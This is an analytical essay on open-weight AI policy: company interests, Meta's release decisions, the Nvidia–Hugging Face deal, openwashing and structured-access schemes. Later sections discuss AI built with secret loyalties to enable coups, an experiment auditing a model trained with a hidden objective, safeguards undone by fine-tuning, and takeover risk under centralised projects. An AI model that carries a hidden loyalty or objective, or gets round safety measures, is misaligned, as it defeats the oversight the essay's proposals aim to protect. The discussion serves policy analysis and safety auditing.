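**Palantir** sells companies and governments data-analysis software built partly on AI models. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC in July that the way AI companies charge businesses by the token had gone "completely wrong". Palantir is working with Nvidia on custom open-weight models for US government agencies. Cheap models leave more of a customer's budget for Palantir, though they also make it easier for a competitor to build similar software. Palantir's signature is an odd endorsement of open weights as a check on the state, because an agency that runs its own model through Palantir doesn't have to ask a company like Anthropic whether it objects to surveillance.

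**Venture investors** such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own stakes in many start-ups, which become more valuable if free models reduce their costs. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI, so it would lose something if free models pushed OpenAI's prices down.

**Start-ups that buy access to models** often depend on their own competitors. Replit and Cognition, for example, sell coding tools, and so do OpenAI and Anthropic. An open model gives such a start-up an alternative to buying from a competitor. Two days before the July letter, a trade group told the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups that the companies needed foreign open models as a cheaper option. The start-ups may not keep much of the saving, because rivals can use the same free model and cut their prices. Cohere, another signatory, sells models of its own and could lose customers to a free one.

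**Non-profit bodies** have less to gain. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation sell no chips and promoted open software long before anyone made money from language models. But they depend on companies that benefit from openness. Most of Mozilla's income comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox, and the Linux Foundation collects fees from members including Microsoft, Google and Meta. Both organisations have reason to want more than the letter requests. Mozilla's framework covers training data, code and evaluations, but the letter does not ask companies to publish any of these.

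### The companies that signed late

The letter had 25 signatories on the day it appeared. That day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) described the three most prominent absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as the companies that "would gain most from a crackdown". OpenAI had signed by the next day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google had signed by 26 July, so an interest in selling closed models did not decide the matter for either company.

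They had other interests, though. Google rents out computing power, and OpenAI had published open-weight models the year before. Altman said he wanted the United States to win with both open and proprietary models, The National reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026).

Signing also did not commit anyone to releasing a model. The letter defends ordinary distillation but accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, so OpenAI could sign it and still pursue anyone it accused of copying its models. The late signatures are therefore weak evidence that either company believes in openness, but they count against the idea that closed developers had united behind a ban.

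Amazon still hadn't signed on 26 July, which *Forbes* attributed to its being Anthropic's largest investor, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). But Amazon was on the list Microsoft published as of 3 August, which had more than 270 names. Amazon's interest in hosting other companies' models may have outweighed its interest in Anthropic.

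### Meta's changes of course

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it can give a model away more easily than OpenAI can. When Zuckerberg explained in July 2024 why Meta published its Llama models, he said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, after Meta had spent years building iPhone apps under Apple's rules. And he expected outsiders to improve Llama until it became a standard, as Linux had.

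A year later, in July 2025, he was more cautious, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. By then Meta had begun trying to catch up with the leading developers, starting with an investment of more than $14 billion in the data company Scale AI. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* noted that open release might no longer be the default for Meta's most advanced models. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, and kept its weights private.

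Meta still made most of its money from advertising in April 2026, so the main commercial reason for openness that Zuckerberg gave in 2024 still applied. He may have closed the model because he had become more worried about safety, or because Meta wanted to keep the results of its heavy spending to itself. Outsiders can't tell which, because Meta would have closed the model in either case.

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg changed direction again. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights that runs on a laptop, and he promised to publish a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. In a 6,500-word essay he argued that the biggest danger from AI was one government or company having too much control over it. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks other people discuss. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta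 pitches another reboot* (2026) instead treated the announcement as one more attempt to rescue a struggling AI strategy.

Meta kept its promise and released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). That was about six months after the closed original and nine weeks after the promise, which Axios reported as being for the "coming weeks".

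Meta did not stay open when its position changed. It published its best models while it hoped to set a standard, stopped when it thought it might compete at the frontier, and resumed when several Chinese companies were already giving away strong models. A company in that position loses little by publishing. Releasing a model clearly ahead of everyone else's would test Zuckerberg's principles much better, but Meta has not had one to release. People who build on Muse Spark Open can keep it, but they can't count on getting its successor.

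Zuckerberg's policy requests also suit Meta. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he wants fewer restrictions on the data that American developers may train on. That would help Meta's closed models as much as its open ones. He defends distillation, which mostly benefits companies that are behind. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models, which is a point in his favour because those models compete with his own. But Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that he wants to keep the controls on selling advanced chips to China. Those controls slow down the same competitors. Critics call Amodei self-interested when he asks for chip controls, and they could say the same of Zuckerberg with about as much justification.

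He has proposed one check on Meta itself, which is to have its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models. This check isn't strong, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes through a special class of shares and could replace directors who opposed him.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, and 18 million developers use it. Nvidia announced on 3 September that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*.

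The price is easier to understand if Hugging Face is a complement to Nvidia's chips. The site doesn't need to earn much itself if it leads more people to run their own models and buy chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) quotes Huang's promises that the site will keep supporting models "from every model builder" and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware.

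Nvidia could keep both promises and still favour itself. Some commenters pointed out that it might, for instance, make sure popular models run fastest on its own chips. AMD, which makes competing chips and also signed the July letter, would then have to rely on a rival's website to reach developers.

In late October, Stan (2026) reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden and also covers Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia has promised to keep that software open too. Investigators have also asked whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who bought its other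 products. None of this shows that Nvidia broke the law, and the department may never bring a case.

Even if Nvidia abused its position, it would have less power over users than a closed developer. It couldn't take back weights that people had already downloaded, and other sites could host copies where the licences allowed it. But it could still influence which models people notice and which chips they find convenient. People who support open weights because they dislike concentration ought to be uncomfortable with that market power.

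### Openwashing

Critics accuse a company of "openwashing" when it claims more openness than it provides. The best-known academic version of the charge comes from David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). Whittaker is the president of the messaging service Signal, and West is a director of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The three accept that open systems can be easier to examine, reuse and build on, but argue that openness alone won't make the industry less concentrated, because a few companies still control the chips, the data and much of the software for developing AI. They think companies use the word "open" to win favourable rules while keeping those advantages.

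*Rethinking the AI Race*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that under the licence for Llama 4, a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs Meta's permission, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". Very few companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta. The limit therefore hardly affects a university or a newspaper, but it lets Meta withhold Llama from the companies best able to challenge it. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with no such limit, according to Davison (2026) in *Meta launches open AI model*.

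Unpublished training data is a more persistent problem, and it limits how far outsiders can inspect a model. Meta did not publish the training data for Llama 4, and an Apache licence on a model's weights doesn't oblige the developer to publish its data.

Widder, Whittaker and West also worry that when outsiders build with a company's tools, the company can easily absorb their work into its own products and hire people who already know its methods. PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build models, began at Meta, and its main competitor, TensorFlow, began at Google. This part of the charge looks weaker for Meta today, because the company handed PyTorch to a foundation in 2022 and Muse Spark Open runs on software from several organisations, including Apple and Nvidia.

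Supporters of partial openness reply that a model can be useful to the public without deserving the label "open source". Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would analyse an attack, and they could use GLM-5.2 without seeing its training data. A hospital that wants to keep its records on site needs weights and a licence that permits its use. This is a good reply to the claim that such releases are worthless, but it doesn't justify the wrong label, which can have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of the paperwork it requires of others, so a company could benefit from calling its model open source. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that limits the number of users doesn't qualify as open source.

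### Why governments take sides

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. A foreign business may not want to send its data to a server in China, but it can run a Chinese model on its own machines. American chip controls also make it hard for Chinese developers to serve users worldwide, and other people can run a published model on their own chips. Publishing also advertises a developer that few foreigners have heard of, and it takes revenue from American companies that sell something similar.

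China's government has its own reasons to support openness, and it promoted open-source AI in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025. Countries that build on Chinese models are more likely to adopt Chinese standards. Cheap models also help Chinese manufacturers of phones, cars and robots, because these products complement AI. But the government's interest could change. Foreigners can retrain a downloaded model to discuss subjects that Chinese censors forbid, and China would have little reason to release a model that gave it a military advantage. Its support for openness is therefore probably conditional, much like Meta's.

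American policy has a similar pattern. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open models partly because they might become global standards. A year later, during the dispute over distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies, according to Formosa Deportiva. In August the administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, The Straits Times reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions. The exemption is convenient for American companies that publish models, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a dangerous flaw matters more in a model that nobody can withdraw.

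Both governments seem to want the rest of the world to depend on models from their own country. Other countries may still benefit from that rivalry, since a ministry in Kenya or Brazil can download models from both without having to trust either government's motives.

### When interested people are right

Nvidia would probably have signed the July letter whether or not open weights made the world safer, so its signature is very weak evidence that they do. That doesn't make the letter's claims less likely to be true, and the same reasoning applies to Anthropic's warnings.

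Each side's admissions against its own interests deserve more weight. Amodei's company loses business to free models, yet he accepts that they widen access and give customers more control. The letter's signatories acknowledge that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", even though they want people to use open weights. The two sides still disagree about whether defenders or attackers gain more from a capable open model. Each side's answer suits its business, so tests and records of real attacks are a better guide than the number of companies that signed a letter.

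## Sharing capability without releasing everything

A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights, or publish weights that lack some dangerous ability. A government can also divide control of AI among several bodies while the weights stay private. People who propose such arrangements hope to avoid choosing between arming attackers and leaving a few people in charge. Four questions help to compare them:

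- Who can use the capability?
- Who can cut them off?
- What stops them from misusing it?
- Who checks the gatekeeper, meaning whoever makes these decisions?

When a model's weights are open, anyone with the hardware can use it, and nobody can cut them off. Little stops misuse, and there is no gatekeeper to hold in check.

### Early access for defenders

*Structured access* means that a developer gives chosen users conditional access to a model but keeps the weights. Its most prominent use in 2026 was for models that are good at hacking.

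On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It gave the model to defenders through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

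According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. These included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, citing the *Financial Times*, names NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the payments network Swift and Samsung among the new organisations.

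About 200 members is very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations and people that Anthropic itself expects to need such tools. But a fix can reach many more people than the model does. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a dentist with a laptop is safer even if she has never heard of Mythos. The scheme won't help her with the booking system that a local firm wrote for her practice, and attackers may turn to software like that once the big targets become harder to attack.

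Access has widened since. From 6 October, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* accepts customers on ordinary paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company now offers the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky work in hacking and biology, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2.

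Anthropic also stores Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. A bank that searches its code with Mythos may therefore leave a list of its unfixed flaws on another company's computers for a month. Anthropic is working on a version of the monitoring that keeps the data with the customer.

OpenAI has a similar system. In August it gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first it rated "Critical" for hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but limit its most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and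 that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI said defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue would get access later.

### The gatekeeper's choice

Under these schemes, two companies decide who gets the best protection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get into the Mythos programme. A security firm with Mythos may find flaws that a rival without it would miss, so admitting only one of them could decide which wins customers.

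Both gatekeepers also sell security products. Anthropic offers a code scanner called Claude Security, while OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. None of these reports shows either company turning away a competitor unfairly. Outsiders would struggle to find out if either did, especially since OpenAI won't say whom it admitted.

Countries also depend on the same decisions. Mint names countries in Europe, Asia, North America and Oceania, but none in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic says it intends to reach much further, but until it does, a ministry in Nairobi has to wait for fixes from others.

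The US government can also overrule the company that controls access. On 9 June Anthropic was offering its Mythos Preview users an upgrade to Mythos 5, and three days later the export order forced it to switch Mythos 5 off. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. When the government relented, Anthropic restored the model to what it called "a set of US organizations". A foreign hospital that relies on this kind of access for its cyber defence therefore depends on the US government as well as on Anthropic.

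Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually take over this work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from applicants it rejected. It might have good reason to keep the list of members secret, since attackers could use it to find out who holds valuable access, but it could still show the list to legislators.

### Release decided by testing

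Amodei instead proposes basing release decisions on what a model can do, and applying the same tests to open and closed models.

Suppose a regulator approves a model only if testers posing as criminals complete no more than 5% of a set of dangerous tasks. The testers might complete 2% using a closed model with its filters on, and 40% using the same weights without filters. The closed model would pass, and an open release of the same weights would fail. This is fair to open developers as long as the testers also try hard to get past the closed model's filters and take into account that somebody might steal its weights.

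Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that open models should face stricter triggers. This is notable because their framework, from November, is partly the work of Z.ai, which publishes its own GLM models. Its co-author is Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework has six stages:

1. Identify what an open release adds to the danger, such as the loss of monitoring.
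2. Set thresholds. A release is unacceptable if the danger from the model's abilities, its possible users and the places they might use it exceeds what society can absorb.
3. Analyse the model by attacking it as a skilled criminal would, including fine-tuning it for harm, and compare the result with what existing tools can already do.
4. Evaluate the results and put the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
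5. Reduce the risk, mainly with measures that take effect before release or survive it.
6. Assign responsibility to the developer, the sites that host the model and the companies that adapt it.

The developer can publish a green model outright, but should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one. It should repeat the relevant tests after any material change, such as giving the model new tools.

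The framework gives no formula for weighing these factors and leaves the decision to the developer. It also deliberately leaves out the danger of AI escaping human control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. That is debatable, because OpenAI could pause its own models after the July attack, but nobody could pause every copy of an open model with the same fault.

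Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai gave more users access, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Anthropic's researchers still got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques. The staged release gave defenders some warning, but attackers eventually got the same weights as everyone else.

A delay is useful only if defenders can finish their work in time. Anthropic says the model finds flaws so quickly that the slow part is now checking, reporting and fixing them. If maintainers fixed 1,000 a month, they would need ten months to fix the 10,000 that Glasswing's partners found in the first eight weeks. In June Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, and GLM-5.3 was building complete attacks on its own only five months after Mythos Preview appeared. In biology,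 defenders could need years to develop a vaccine, so a model might stay closed long after better models had appeared.

### Removing an ability before release

A developer could publish a model sooner if the weights lacked the dangerous ability. The most successful method so far is to filter the training data so that the model never learns, for example, how to make a virus more infectious. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They resisted far better than models given safeguards after training, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

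Filtering has worked less well in other attempts. OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think it works for entire fields of science, but not for niche topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone pastes into a prompt or lets it look up, so filtering is more of an obstacle to a beginner who doesn't know what to look for than to a biologist who already has the papers.

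Filtering out dangerous knowledge is less promising for hacking than for virology. A programmer has to understand how attacks work to write secure software, so removing that knowledge would probably make the model worse at defence too. Developers could therefore filter out parts of virology, where defence is slow, and rely on giving defenders early access in computer security.

**Tamper resistance** means training a finished model so that fine-tuning can't easily restore what the developer removed. It works badly at present. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have defeated leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed knowledge, which suggests that the methods had hidden the knowledge without erasing it. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make doing so difficult. Even that has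 limited value if one skilled team can do it and then post the altered model for everyone.

**Modular training** steers what a model learns from dangerous data into a separate set of weights, which the developer leaves out of the public version. If it worked, the public could have an open model while vaccine researchers used the complete model under supervision. Tse and colleagues say researchers have shown the technique only at a small scale.

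All three methods protect against misuse by outsiders. They do nothing about concentrated power, because the developer can keep a full version for itself.

### Spreading control

Forethought worries most about a few insiders having abilities that nobody else has, so it would share each ability as widely as its dangers allow. It wants skill at political strategy to be public wherever possible, because one person's monopoly on it seems worse than everyone having it. It would give hacking ability first to people who protect critical systems, and would give several teams of employees, as well as outside auditors, access to the AI that does AI research. It would not spread military ability widely, but would have several government bodies oversee it.

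When a capability can't be made public, Forethought wants board members, auditors and legislators from every major party to get the same access as the company's executives and the head of state. Project Glasswing meets only part of this standard. Anthropic picked members because they maintain important software, which is sensible for preventing cyberattacks but does little to help an opposition party or a court check the government.

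Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could subvert the whole force by building a secret loyalty into its AI. These suppliers must not all rely on the same developer's AI either. If three robot makers used one developer's AI to design their systems, all three systems would share any loyalty that developer had hidden in it.

Several suppliers may still be too few. If an army buys its robots in equal shares from three suppliers, one disloyal supplier controls a third of them. Davidson thought robots making up 10% of an army might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. The remaining robots must therefore be ready to resist, which requires clear orders in advance about whom to defend. Splitting the contract also doesn't stop a president who openly demands obedience from every supplier.

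Rules about whom AI may serve are meant for that case. Forethought proposes that government AI should follow the law, carry out only legitimate state functions and refuse to serve a party or an individual. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Somebody still has to interpret such rules when they are unclear:

- If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers gain enormous power.
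- If it defers to a committee or a court, that body could stage a coup itself.
- If it uses its own judgement, someone may find a loophole that the writers never imagined.

Forethought has no complete solution, and recommends testing the rules against a huge number of strange cases before anyone relies on them.

Outsiders also have to check that a model follows its published rules. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, its training data and the code that produced both. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of the weights in several places, so that later tampering would be detectable.

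An experiment from Anthropic supports giving auditors that much access. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. A real audit could be much harder, because these teams knew there was something odd to find and nobody was using a superhuman AI to fool them. The result still suggests that published weights alone may not be enough to expose a secret loyalty, and that an auditor with full access to a closed model might do better than the public with an open one.

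### Public computing and competition law

Auditors and academics need computing power to run their tests. Governments have begun to provide it, for example through the National AI Research Resource in the United States and Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster.

If each of Isambard-AI's chips manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole machine would need about 53 days to do the 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro. Grok 4, at roughly 50 times as many, would take more than seven years. In practice both would take longer, because researchers share the machine among many projects. Public computing on this scale can support independent testing, fine-tuning and perhaps an open model some way behind the frontier, but it can't provide a rival to the leading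 companies. The government that owns such a machine also decides who may use it, so an independent board should allocate the time so that critics of the government can get some.

Competition law can keep more suppliers in business by blocking mergers or punishing a dominant company that shuts out its rivals. The EU's Data Act has a related aim, and from January 2027 it bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers. Authorities can also examine investments that make suppliers less independent than they look. For example, Amazon is the largest investor in Anthropic, so a ministry that buys AI from both is not using two fully independent suppliers.

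But American courts seldom force a company to deal with its competitors, so a security firm that couldn't get Mythos would probably struggle to win a case there. Competition cases also take years, and they concern markets, so a company can build an army loyal to a president without breaking any competition rule.

### One project or several

Some people would instead merge the leading developers into one supervised project. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams skip precautions to beat one another, so a team with no rivals has no reason to skip them. A single project could also spend more on safety, and it would have only one set of weights to protect from theft.

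In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson examined a merger of the leading Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. They concluded that it would end the race among Western companies, but found its effect on the race with China unclear. The merged project's leaders might feel safe enough to slow down or might use their pooled resources to go faster, and China might speed up in response. The effect on security was also uncertain, since a single project could afford better protection but might attract bigger attacks sooner. The merger would clearly concentrate power, and for that reason they tentatively judged it harmful on balance, though they were very unsure. They thought it more useful to make either arrangement safer than to campaign for one.

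Forethought argues that it would be very dangerous for someone to capture a single AI project because no other developer would have AI good enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and the project's own AI might be too compromised to do so. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models to anyone else. The army and the government would depend on it for everything, so any hidden flaw or loyalty would affect both at once.

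But having several projects gives a plotter more places to try. Suppose that each project has a 2% chance of being captured by a plotter, independently of the others. With five projects, the chance that at least one is captured is about 9.6%. If the other four can usually stop the plotter, so that only one capture in ten ends in a takeover, the overall risk of a takeover is about 1%. With a single project, if 80% of captures end in a takeover, the risk is 1.6%. Better supervision could reverse this result. If concentrating every inspector on the single project cut its chance of capture to 1%, the risk would fall to 0.8%, slightly below that of five projects. The case for centralising therefore depends on whether the supervisors would be better and stay independent, which is hardest to guarantee when the supervisor is the government that wants the AI.

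An international project that included China could end the race between countries as well, but it would leave no comparable developer outside to resist it. Partners may also stop cooperating. Forethought offers the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States shared control over the atomic bomb, as a model for dividing decisions between countries. Three years later, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. An ally that wants lasting influence over a joint AI project would be wise to keep some of the chips and a copy of the weights in its own country.

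If governments centralise AI development in one project, Forethought recommends letting several organisations sell access to its models, and giving legislators, courts and preferably allied countries oversight of the project. That would spread use of the models more than control over them, because the project could still stop supplying the sellers. Binding limits on the pace of development might make the race less intense without merging the competing projects, though somebody would have to enforce them.

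The table compares how these arrangements affect four hazards.

| Arrangement | Misuse by outsiders | Takeover by company insiders | Abuse by a government | Racing between developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Worse for dangerous abilities | Helps if the model is close to the best | Mixed: users keep access, but the state can use the model too | Probably worse |
| Early access for defenders | Helps in hacking if fixes arrive in time | Helps little while the company chooses the members | Helps little, since a government can order a cut-off | Little effect |
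| Release after tests and delay | Helps | Helps only if the tests cover internal models | Could add to the government's power | Helps if everyone must wait |
| Open weights with filtered data | Helps in biology, unproven in hacking | No effect on the full version the company keeps | Much like other open weights | Much like other open weights |
| Same access for auditors and all major parties | Slightly worse, as more people could leak it | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
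| Several military suppliers, with loyalty audits | Little effect | Helps against secret loyalties | Helps little if a leader can demand obedience from all | Little effect |
| Public computing | Depends on who gets access | Helps outsiders test models | Depends on who allocates the time | Little effect at present scale |
| Competition law | Little effect | Limits market power only | Little effect | May keep more rivals in the race |
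| One central project | Helps if security is good | Much worse if anyone captures it | Much worse if the government controls it | Ends it among the members |
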